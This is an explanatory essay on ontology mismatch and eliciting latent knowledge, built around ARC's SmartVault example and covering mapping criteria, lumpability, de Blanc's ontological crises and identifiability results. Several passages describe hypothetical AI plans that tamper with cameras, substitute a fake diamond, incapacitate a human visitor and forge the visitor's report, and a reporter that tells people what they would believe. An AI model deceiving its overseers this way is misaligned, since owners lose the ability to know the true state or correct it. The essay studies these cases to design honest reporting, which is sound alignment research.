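# Ontology Mismatch: Mapping an AI's Model of the World onto a Human's

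## What is an ontology mismatch between a person's model of the world and an AI's?

In computer science, an ontology is the set of variables and relations a model uses to describe the world. Two models can forecast the same events with different ontologies. For example, one weather model may contain fronts and storms, while another contains only the pressure and temperature at each point of a grid. An ontology mismatch is a difference like this, where the variables of one model are not simply variables of the other. A mismatch between a person's model and an AI's is a practical problem because people frame their questions and goals in their own variables, while the AI's forecasts may rest on quite different ones. Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the AI's model corresponds to the human's. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend,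 have written about it since at least 2011.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building is full of sensors and actuators that work together in complicated ways. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it for them. At the core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out that sequence. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. People judge the forecast images, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good.

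Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person has to judge them by the predicted camera image. That image can look the same whether the actions stop the thief, swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or put a false image in front of the lens. More cameras would catch the cruder tricks, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on extra cameras, because a system that searches over sophisticated plans may find one that fools every sensor at once.

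People look to the predictor for the fact they need. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, its computation must account for the tampering somewhere. But that information isn't labeled, and there may be no single variable to label.

### Two models of one room

To state the difficulty exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human and the predictor both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, called nodes, in which arrows run from parent nodes to the nodes that depend on them, and each node has a probability distribution given the values of its parents. A node for "the camera shows a diamond" could have two parents, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "someone has tampered with the camera". Multiplying the distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of the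 world:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The camera image is an observable, a variable whose value both the person and the AI can see. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal and whether someone has tampered with the camera are hidden variables (also called latent variables), which nobody sees and a model infers. Inference means using the observables to calculate probabilities for the hidden variables. Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal with probability 0.9, someone has tampered with the camera with probability 0.05, independently of the diamond, and the camera shows a diamond if either is true. The probability of seeing a diamond is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. Seeing one raises the probability that the diamond is there from 0.9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.994.

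This takes a line of arithmetic with three nodes, but thirty yes-or-no nodes already have about a billion joint states. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling from a large network remains simple, because a program can start at the top and draw each node in turn. But working backwards from an observation to its best explanation can be extremely hard, and a realistic system would have to approximate.

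The human's network contains a node for the question "where is the diamond?", with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has one node for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. A room ten metres square and five metres high, divided into one-centimetre cubes, would need 500 million of these nodes. The two networks share three observables: the footage from before the system acts, the actions it takes, and the footage that follows. The predictor takes the earlier footage and the actions as given, computes a joint distribution over everything else, and outputs its distribution for the later footage. A person who labels training examples sees all three observables and infers the values of the other nodes in the human's network from them.

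A mapping is a rule that takes the state of the AI's model and gives the value of each human node, or a probability distribution over its values. In this example the mapping is easy to write. A program searches the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human node to that option. But the programmer needed to know that the predictor's nodes stand for positions. With a trained model, nobody supplies that information, and the nodes may not stand for positions.

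### Independence, information and activations

Conditional independence comes up wherever researchers compare two models. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once someone knows the third, learning either one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. In symbols, P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Suppose two cameras film the pedestal, and the diamond is there half the time. Each camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9 when the diamond is there and 0.1 when it is not, and the cameras' errors are independent. Someone who learns only that camera one shows a diamond should raise the probability that camera two shows one from 0.5 to 0.82. Someone who knows that the diamond is there should put that probability at 0.9, whatever camera one shows.

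Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, in bits, by the formula −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If a diamond is safe with probability 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution Q substitutes for another distribution P, by the formula Σ p log₂(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being safe and a person assigns 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits with the predictor's distribution as P and 0.53 bits with the person's as P. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the order of the distributions.

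A real predictor would be a neural network, which has no labelled nodes. It consists of layers of simple units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every input. One frame of video might yield several thousand activations in a single layer. A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate a given variable from these activations. For the vault, they could record the activations for thousands of frames in which they know whether the diamond is present, then fit a weighted sum that separates the frames with a diamond from those without.

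### Why reason about Bayesian networks at all?

Christiano and colleagues do not expect a trained network to carry out a single procedure on one large graph. It may use rough heuristics, keep different models for different situations, reason deductively, or run algorithms that no one has thought of. A person's beliefs do not form a Bayesian network either, and a realistic model of them would be too rich to represent the diamond's location with a single node.

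They defend the Bayesian test case by appealing to their method, which is to look for one conceivable predictor on which each proposal fails. They work this way because they want a training method that gets honest answers out of a predictor however it works. Bayesian inference is a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, so a proposal that breaks down on it fails by their standard, however rare such predictors may be. They add that a messy predictor probably uses something like Bayesian inference among its other strategies, that they found similar failures in several other simple test cases, and that messiness is more likely to make honest reporting harder than easier. They expect the arguments to carry over immediately to richer probabilistic models, but are less sure about systems that are not Bayesian at all.

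The defence justifies using Bayesian networks to rule methods out, because a method that fails on one cannot be the general solution that ARC is after. Success is weaker evidence because the test is easy, and Christiano and colleagues accept that work on messier systems, and eventually experiments, would have to follow. The simplification also gives the theorist a list of the variables, which a neural network does not.

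### Finer, higher and messier

We should expect mismatches because nothing in ordinary training favours the variables that people use. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error, keeps whatever helps prediction. Scientists revise their picture of the world through changes that people can understand, and there is no reason for the two processes to reach the same knowledge equally easily. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that predicts how a protein folds could well take much less compute to train than one that can explain why. In the worst case, the best predictive model drops familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". It could also keep the nodes but change their meaning, which would be worse if no one noticed.

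In the textbook case, the AI describes the world in finer detail than people do. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI's model contains only atoms, or in terms of the standard model of particle physics while the AI's model consists of vibrating strings. The SmartVault example, with its node for every position, is another such case. Christiano and colleagues consider these cases useful to think about but unlikely in practice. They also consider them comparatively benign, because scientists can often trace how the new structures make up the old ones, which makes the right translation relatively easy to pick out.

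An AI's model may instead sit at a higher level and skip variables that matter to people. For example, a model might make long-range forecasts from unfamiliar laws about memes and social change that never mention what any individual believes or prefers. A question about one person's beliefs then has no ready answer in the model's state, unlike a question about a solid body, which a count of atoms can answer. Answering it requires working out what the laws imply for individuals. The model would still forecast well what individuals say, so any component trained to answer questions could learn to work out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence instead of translating the model's state into human terms.

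Christiano and colleagues fear messy mismatches most "by far". In these, the AI's model can't be described as finer or higher-level than a person's, or perhaps as an abstraction of any kind. They suggest that a model's rules about how to reason might be so interwoven with its beliefs about the world that the two can't be separated, or that a model might work directly on a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. People at least know in which direction to look for a mapping between atoms and rigid bodies, but they don't know this for a messy mismatch, and they may lack the words for what the model represents even where it reflects reality well.

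The evidence for this fear was thin. Researchers recognised some internal structures in the large language models of 2021 but could not interpret a great many of the computations. The fear also rested on a suspicion that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. Christiano and colleagues grant that such models may compute mostly with human concepts that nobody has yet located. They object that this hopeful view lacks imagination, but they don't claim that anyone has refuted it. They treat ontology identification as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the wider problem of getting a trained model to report what it represents. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

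### From ontological crises to trained predictors

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described this problem a decade before the SmartVault example, and is the earliest account that Christiano and colleagues know of. It considers an agent whose programmers have written its goal as a utility function, a rule that scores states in the agent's own model. If the agent later adopts a better model, the old goal may have no meaning in it. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a procedure for carrying goals from one small model to another. He rejects defining the goal over the agent's sensory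 inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, because a sensory signal is only a proxy for what the builders want to see in the world. The agent may manipulate that signal, as the AI may with the SmartVault's camera.

The best-known illustration of the problem is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website he founded. He asks for a program with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because its definition looks precise: a carbon atom counts if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The first remaining obstacle, the unknown substrate, is that the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. The second is the unknown representation. Even if the programmers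 had a complete physics and knew exactly what diamond is, they could still be unable to find where the agent's model represents it.

The Arbital page considers what happens if programmers force the agent to describe the world in atoms. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is then a universe of classical atoms, in which a program can count the diamonds directly. But none of these universes naturally explains the results of quantum experiments. The simplest remaining hypothesis is a classical universe containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in that imaginary outer universe, with unforeseeable consequences for the real one. The page predicts that the problem will arise long before a revolution in physics, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already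 models.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argued that the ontology identification problem is many problems of unequal difficulty. Some arise from changes in the level of detail, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. Others arise from context, where the level of detail stays the same but the meaning changes. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and a grave insult in another. ARC's later examples deal with the structure of models and don't treat context as a separate source of problems.

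*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) shifted the focus from the agent's physics to human values. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are hidden variables in a human model, inferred from light and sound. They care about the actual state of these things rather than their own estimate of it; a person wants a missing friend to be well, even if no news will ever come. An AI that serves human values therefore needs to find out which variables in the world, or in its own model, correspond to the hidden variables in the human's, and what "correspond" means here. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and is useful for prediction, so an alien could find it too. But sometimes a human variable has no counterpart. For example, a person may sincerely wish ghosts to be happy, even though "ghost" probably picks out nothing. Wentworth describes a dilemma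 in which an AI that adopts the human model inherits its errors, while an AI that uses a better model may not represent the things people value.

In a reply under the post, the writer whose earlier work gave it its name disputes part of the remedy. The writer argues that no general rule for matching models should come from outside, because people already have ways of coping when something they valued turns out not to exist, and an AI should learn the ways they endorse on reflection. This argument is persuasive about ghosts but less helpful for a diamond that is plainly either in the room or not.

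Christiano and colleagues at ARC considered only clear cases of that kind. Earlier writers had mostly pictured an agent that revises its own ontology and must carry its goals across the change. The ARC researchers instead considered a predictor already trained by gradient descent, alongside a human's model, and sought true answers to simple questions. They call this mostly a difference of framing and credit the earlier researchers with the problem itself. Their framing removes the question of substrate, since everyone agrees what it means for the diamond to be gone, but the predictor's representation is still unknown. It also lets them exclude borderline cases. Their problem covers a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one who replaces its atoms with other carbon atoms, one at a time over many years.

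## What would a correct mapping be, and why is an exact correspondence too much to ask?

In the SmartVault example, a programmer who knows that the predictor's nodes stand for positions can write down the mapping and see that it is right. With a trained model there may be several candidate mappings, and we need a standard of correctness to choose between them. An obvious standard, that the mapping should make the two models match, would rule out good mappings and allow some bad ones.

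### Six possible requirements

A state of a model gives a value to every node. Let s be a state of the AI's model, h a state of the human's, and φ the mapping. Tₐ(s, s′) is the probability that the AI's model moves from s to s′ in one time step, and Tₕ(h, h′) is the corresponding probability for the human's model. If the models include actions, each action has its own set of these probabilities.

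| Requirement | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| One-to-one match | Each AI node A has one human partner σ(A), and no human node is left over. There is an arrow A → B exactly when there is an arrow σ(A) → σ(B), and the conditional probabilities are equal. |
| Function | h = φ(s), where each human node may depend on many AI nodes. |
| Function that commutes | For every s and h′, the sum of Tₐ(s, s′) over all s′ with φ(s′) = h′ equals Tₕ(φ(s), h′). |
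| Probabilistic mapping that commutes | φₛ(h) is the probability of h given s. For every s and h′, Σ Tₐ(s, s′) φₛ′(h′) over all s′ equals Σ φₛ(h) Tₕ(h, h′) over all h. |
| Mapping within a stated error | The KL divergence between the two sides of that equation is at most ε, either for every s or on average. |
| Mapping for clear questions | For each clear question in an ordinary situation, φ(s) gives the true answer. |

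The mapping commutes with updating if updating the AI's model and then mapping the result into human terms gives the same result as mapping first and then updating the human's model. Some condition of this kind seems necessary, because requiring only that the mapping be a function of the AI's state excludes almost nothing. A rule that set the diamond's location by the time of day would also be such a function.

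### Why nodes and arrows need not line up

A one-to-one match fails when the models differ in granularity. In the SmartVault, nearly all of the predictor's position nodes would have no counterpart in the human's model. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect only that each human node is some function of the predictor's nodes, possibly a great many of them.

Even with equal numbers of nodes, different graphs can produce the same probabilities. Suppose the diamond is in the room half the time and the camera is right 90% of the time. One network has an arrow from the diamond to the image, with P(diamond) = 0.5 and P(image shows a diamond | diamond) = 0.9. Another has the arrow reversed, with P(image shows a diamond) = 0.5 and P(diamond | image shows a diamond) = 0.9. Both give the same joint distribution, so observations alone can't distinguish them. A person would draw the first network,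 because moving the diamond changes the image but editing the image doesn't move the diamond. Training a model only to predict doesn't favor that direction over the reverse.

The nodes themselves can differ too. Suppose a vault has two locks, and each is shut half the time, independently of the other. The person's nodes are "left lock shut" and "right lock shut". The AI's nodes are "left lock shut" and "locks in the same position", which are also independent and true half the time. Each network has two unconnected nodes with even odds, so the networks can be matched perfectly, node for node. But neither AI node means "right lock shut". If that node is paired with "locks in the same position", the answer is wrong whenever the left lock is open. The correct mapping uses both AI nodes. The right lock is shut if the left one is shut and the positions agree, or if the left one is open and they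 differ. Theorems about natural latents give some conditions under which two models cannot differ in this way. A natural latent is a hidden variable that can be learned from each part of the observations and that makes those parts independent once its value is known.

### A vault that is sometimes open

An invented example shows how easily a good mapping can fail to commute with the dynamics. The AI's model has three states: "in room, vault locked", "in room, vault open" and "gone". In each time step, a thief takes the diamond with probability 0.01 if the vault is locked and 0.20 if it is open. If the diamond isn't stolen, the vault is locked in the next step with probability 0.9 and open with probability 0.1, whether or not it was locked before. A stolen diamond never comes back. The human's model has only "in room" and "gone". The natural mapping sends both of the AI's "in room" states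 to the human's "in room", and "gone" to "gone".

The human's model has a single probability of moving from "in room" to "gone". For the human's model to commute exactly with the AI's, that probability would have to be both 0.01, for when the vault is locked, and 0.20, for when it is open, which is impossible.

This is a known condition in the theory of Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) credits John Kemeny and Laurie Snell with the early research on lumpability, the question of when a Markov chain remains one after its states are grouped. Strict lumpability requires the grouped process to be a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution. Kemeny and Snell's condition for this is that all the states in a group have the same total probability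 of moving into any given group.

*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes lumpable cases as rare and notes that some chains are lumpable only under the trivial groupings, which keep every state separate or merge them all. The three-state vault is such a chain, since merging any two of its states breaks the condition. Merging all three satisfies the condition because a one-state model makes no predictions that could be wrong, so a mapping can commute perfectly and still contain no information.

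The person can still choose the best single number. With 90% of the weight on "locked", that number is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. The KL divergence, with the AI's forecast as the true distribution, is about 0.01 bits when the vault is locked and 0.33 bits when it is open, or about 0.04 bits on average. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) uses a similar method to shrink models of many interacting agents. It averages the unequal transition probabilities, weighting each state by its long-run share of the time, because those weights give the lowest KL divergence per step. Here the long-run share of "gone" is 100%, so the weights have to be calculated for the case where the diamond is still in the room.

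The single number works as well as it does because the vault's position changes at random in every step. If each vault kept its initial position, the surviving diamonds would increasingly be the ones in locked vaults. After ten steps without a theft, the best number would have fallen from 0.029 to about 0.012. A human model with two states cannot keep track of this change.

The mapping is still correct, because it labels all three states correctly. The error is in the human's forecasts, and the human can avoid it by letting the AI's model do the forecasting and translating only the outcome. Suppose the human asks whether the diamond will be in the room after the next step. If the vault is open, a reporter that updates the AI's model first and then maps the result will give a probability of 0.80. A human who made the forecast from the label "in room" would give 0.971.

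A probabilistic mapping can make the two models commute exactly in this example, but only by giving worse answers. Suppose the mapping returns "in room" with probability 1 for the locked vault, 0.808 for the open vault and 0 for "gone", and the human's theft probability stays at 0.029. If we start from the open vault and update the AI's model first, the diamond survives with probability 0.8, and the mapping then returns "in room" with an average probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.808 = 0.981, so the result is 0.785. If we map first, we get 0.808, which the human's update multiplies by 0.971, and the result is again 0.785. From the locked vault, both routes give 0.971. The equation holds for every state, but when the vault is open and the diamond is still in the room, the mapping gives a 19% chance that it is gone, in effect using "gone" to express danger.

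Comparing the two models' camera predictions would expose this. If the camera shows the diamond whenever it is there, the AI's model gives a picture of a diamond a probability of 1, while the translated state gives it only 0.81. A better criterion would therefore compare predicted observations as well as dynamics.

### De Blanc's approximate match

De Blanc proposed a criterion of this kind in 2011. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state sets the probabilities of what the agent senses. A transition matrix T for each action and a single sensor matrix A describe the model. Model 0 is the old ontology, in which the programmers defined the agent's goal, and model 1 is its replacement. When mapping between a person and an AI, model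 0 would be the person's and model 1 the AI's. Both models use the same actions and sensory signals.

The mapping φ takes each state of model 1 to a probability distribution over the states of model 0. It also translates the goal, because the value of a state in model 1 is the average value of the model 0 states it maps to. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference, and to come close to a one-to-one match when the models are nearly identical. Since a one-to-one match works in both directions, he adds a second mapping from model 0 to model 1, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse.

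He then requires that each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the result of an action in model 1, one translates the current state into model 0 with φ, applies the action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to model 1's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. A translated state should also give nearly the same sensory predictions as the original. De Blanc measures each gap by KL divergence, with a model's own matrix as the true distribution, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

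Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sum runs over the actions x, and D adds up the divergences for all the states.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor four cells long. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. An exact match is impossible because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

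De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and kept the best result. The new end cells map to the old end cells, the new second cell maps to the old second cell, and the new fourth cell maps to the old third. The new middle cell maps to the old second and third cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. As hoped, the translated goal gives the right-hand cell a value of 1 and every other cell 0.

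De Blanc observes that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old model, whose two inner cells return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it overstates the result for the new model, whose middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. The goal still carries over because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can see in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the agent would now value the new second cell at 1 and the middle cell at about 0.5, and it is hard to say whether that is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

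### When the best fit is the wrong answer

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which this criterion selects the wrong mapping. Suppose that in state X, a thief has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state Y to a person. The correct translation of X is "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But the criterion gives its best score when X maps to Y, because the human's model of Y reproduces exactly what the sensors show next.

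An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that in the human's model, a safe diamond appears in each frame with probability 0.99, because cameras sometimes fail. A tampered camera shows a convincing diamond with probability 0.6, because the person expects tampering to be clumsy. The AI's model, however, contains a flawless fake that appears in every frame. Mapping this state to "safe" gives a penalty of log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits per frame, compared with log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits, for mapping it to "tampered with". The closest structural match is therefore the wrong mapping, and it misreports whether the diamond is safe, which is what the owners most need to know.

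De Blanc's criterion offers some protection, because it adds up the mismatches over every action. If one action is to test the diamond by hand, the fake and the real stone lead to different sensations, so mapping the fake to "safe" adds a large mismatch to the total. The counterexample works only if the deception succeeds under every action in the model. Christiano and colleagues count a person who visits the vault as one more sensor, and in their worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. They also say the counterexample would probably not surprise de Blanc, since he did not claim to have a solution for the worst case. Causal abstraction, a stricter test, compares what happens when researchers change variables inside the models.

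### Going through reality

The flawless fake should map to "tampered with" because someone has tampered with the camera, even if that label fits the statistics badly. Christiano and colleagues base their account of correctness on this. They suppose that the human's model and the predictor both forecast well because each has some real correspondence to the world. A correct mapping combines these correspondences, going from the AI's state to the world and then to the human's state. If r gives the state of the world that an AI state represents, and g gives the human description of a state of the world, then φ(s) = g(r(s)). For the fake, r gives an empty pedestal behind a false picture, and g gives "tampered with" and "gone". For the open vault, r gives a room with a diamond in it, and g gives "in room", even though that label leads to poor forecasts.

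Nobody can write down r or g in general. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why we should expect them to exist. They think one possible approach is to understand better, philosophically, how the two models relate, but they are unsure whether this is necessary. To show that a training method fails, they need only a case where everyone can agree on the right answer.

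They work out one such case using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead in the next step. In the example, the grid is the whole universe, and its human inhabitants observe only the total number of live cells in areas of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

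The predictor has learned the true rules. It starts with a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, discards every history that conflicts with the observed counts, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and uses them to predict later counts. The humans think in terms of objects, such as the glider, which has five cells and moves diagonally, and a four-cell object that stays still. They sort confusing patterns into two categories, "active" and "stable". Under their statistical laws, an active pattern emits a glider on 2% of steps and becomes stable on 10%.

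The correct mapping is clear because a glider is a precise pattern of cells. To find the probability that there is a glider at a given place and time, the translator examines each history that the predictor has not ruled out. It adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern appears there:

P(glider at place l and time t) = Σ P(history | counts), over all histories with the glider pattern at l and t

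A different arrangement of cells that produced the same counts could fool a person but not this translator, which checks the cells themselves.

This mapping does not come close to commuting with the dynamics. The grid is deterministic, so a particular active pattern either will or will not emit a glider in the next step, while the human's law gives a 2% chance in both cases. When a glider appears, the human's forecast has a log loss of log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. This loss is no reason to reject the translator. The example is also limited, because "active" things have no fixed size or shape, and no single pattern of cells could define the term.

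For less tidy cases, Christiano and colleagues list some informal signs that a predictor knows an answer is wrong. They look for a question about something definite in the world, whose right and wrong answers are very different. The thing should have visible effects that the person roughly understands, and the AI should understand how people talk about it. Some feature of the AI's computation should reliably track the thing and improve the AI's predictions. In the case being judged, the AI's output should also score better in the real world than it would if the wrong answer were true. This list is the closest they come to explaining what connects an internal state to something outside the AI, but they do not offer it as a definition or know how to check for these signs in an arbitrary system. Until someone solves that problem, they leave the final decision to human judgment.

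### Words that fit the world badly

The step from the world to the human's model can also fail, because the human's nodes may be partly false. Wentworth's ghosts are an extreme case, in which the word probably refers to nothing. Christiano and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which an AI explains influenza by viruses while the people it works for believe in miasma, or bad air. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and these people can explain such a cluster only by miasma. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to report that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not report miasma, even though the people might infer it. These answers are sensible, but they depend on a judgment about what the word was for. Christiano and colleagues say they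 would never accept a case about miasma as a decisive counterexample, because the human's model is too poor to settle the right answer.

A different difficulty arises if a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. There is a diamond on the pedestal at every moment, but the person's concept doesn't settle whether it is still the same one. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. They suggest asking why the chair looks the same. It does because someone chose matching parts, and the answer that nothing has happened to it would be plainly false whether or not it counts as the same chair.

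They treat a strawberry that an AI assembles from scratch in the same way. There may be no fact about whether it is really a strawberry, but it clearly did not come from a strawberry plant. If a person keeps asking where an ordinary strawberry came from, and then where its plant came from, the answers lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

### Are clear questions enough?

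Christiano and colleagues therefore ask only for narrow elicitation, in which the AI must answer questions that already make sense to the person, in situations where the answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. It does not have to explain new concepts, and it may describe events beyond human understanding as chance. But it must distinguish the ordinary explanation for a reassuring picture from the alternatives. For example, people who look safe on camera may be safe, or they may be actors, automata or a film playing in front of the lens.

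This demands much less than an exact match, and Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance it is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare people to the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues also argue that borderline cases should not matter when things are going well, because once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

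That argument works only if the AI's answers separate "clearly yes" from "unclear". Otherwise, an AI that searches through many plans could settle on one that leads to a borderline case, where "yes, they are safe" is a defensible answer. So the reporter must at least recognise when a question has no clear answer, although the line between clear and unclear is itself vague.

Letting a mapping attribute events to chance leaves a larger gap. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number from one to ten, and he says seven because tiny machines have altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account of such choices. If Alice asks for the capital of France and machines make Bob answer "Paris", it would be wrong to say that he learned it at school, because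 people do have an explanation for such answers and in this case it is false. But someone could use the events that people regard as random to change what those people will want years later.

Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation doesn't detect this. They imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in the intervening years looks wrong, so no clear question exposes the advertisement's influence. As a defence, they propose comparing many possible futures. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference between the future selves who would have watched different ones, and nearly all of those selves would think a world of paperclips was a bad outcome. The self who disagrees stands out, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked.

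They point out a weakness in this defence. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a particular composition and pressure, and slowly lose their reason in any other. Most possible atmospheres would then drive people mad, so the comparison would favour madness over sanity. To address this, they would give extra weight to conditions close to those that people are adapted to. The defence also needs the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if it or others had acted differently, and they aren't sure that a solution to narrow elicitation would provide those answers. Narrow elicitation is the right goal for the SmartVault, because theft and camera tampering are clear events with clear descriptions. The larger claim, that narrow elicitation would make powerful AI safe in general, depends on this defence against manipulation, which they call their best guess and have not worked out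 formally.

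## When must two models that predict the same things share their hidden variables?

A person and an AI can agree on every prediction and still explain the world with quite different hidden variables. For example, an AI could perfectly predict what the SmartVault's camera will show and contain nothing that corresponds to the diamond. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which explanation is right. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit W. V. O. Quine with popularizing the problem and cite his essay *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975). Researchers have looked for extra conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must also have hidden variables that translate into each other.

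### Two descriptions of the same data

Suppose a model generates its observations from two independent hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal, and u and v each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. So u and v are also independent standard normals. A second model can draw u and v, calculate z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, and then continue as the first model does. The two models give every possible observation the same probability.

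Yet neither u nor v alone determines z₁. If u is √2, then z₁ and z₂ add up to 2, but they could be 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. Learning u reduces the variance of z₁ only from 1 to ½. A person who thinks in terms of z₁ needs both of the other model's variables to find it. The pairs (z₁, z₂) and (u, v) are coordinates of the same point on two sets of axes, the second turned by 45 degrees with one axis flipped. Any other angle would work as well, so there are infinitely many such pairs, and we can't tell which is right however much data we collect.

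The bell curve is a special case because rotating z₁ and z₂ leaves their joint distribution unchanged when they are independent normals. If they were instead fair coins worth +1 or −1, u would be zero exactly when v was not, so a modeller who insisted on independent variables could reject u and v. But requiring independence isn't always enough to single out one set of variables. In the example of the vault with two locks, "left lock shut" and "locks in the same position" were as independent as the two locks themselves.

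### What equal predictions fix in a neural network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters produces a given distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) therefore asked the weaker question of how different two networks' representations can be when the networks make the same predictions.

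They considered networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible output y into another list of M numbers, g(y). The network's prediction depends on the dot product of the lists, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all outputs y′

Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities and the outputs are diverse enough, then f′(x) = C f(x) for some invertible matrix C, so one network's representation is a linear transformation of the other's.

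The proof compares two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Dividing P(y₁ | x) by P(y₂ | x) cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). Since the two networks give the same probabilities, this quantity is also the same in both:

f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂))

Each pair of outputs gives one linear equation. If there are M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, the equations have exactly one solution for f′(x), and it is a matrix times f(x). This requirement on the pairs is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has far more outputs than that, with about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 numbers in the representation.

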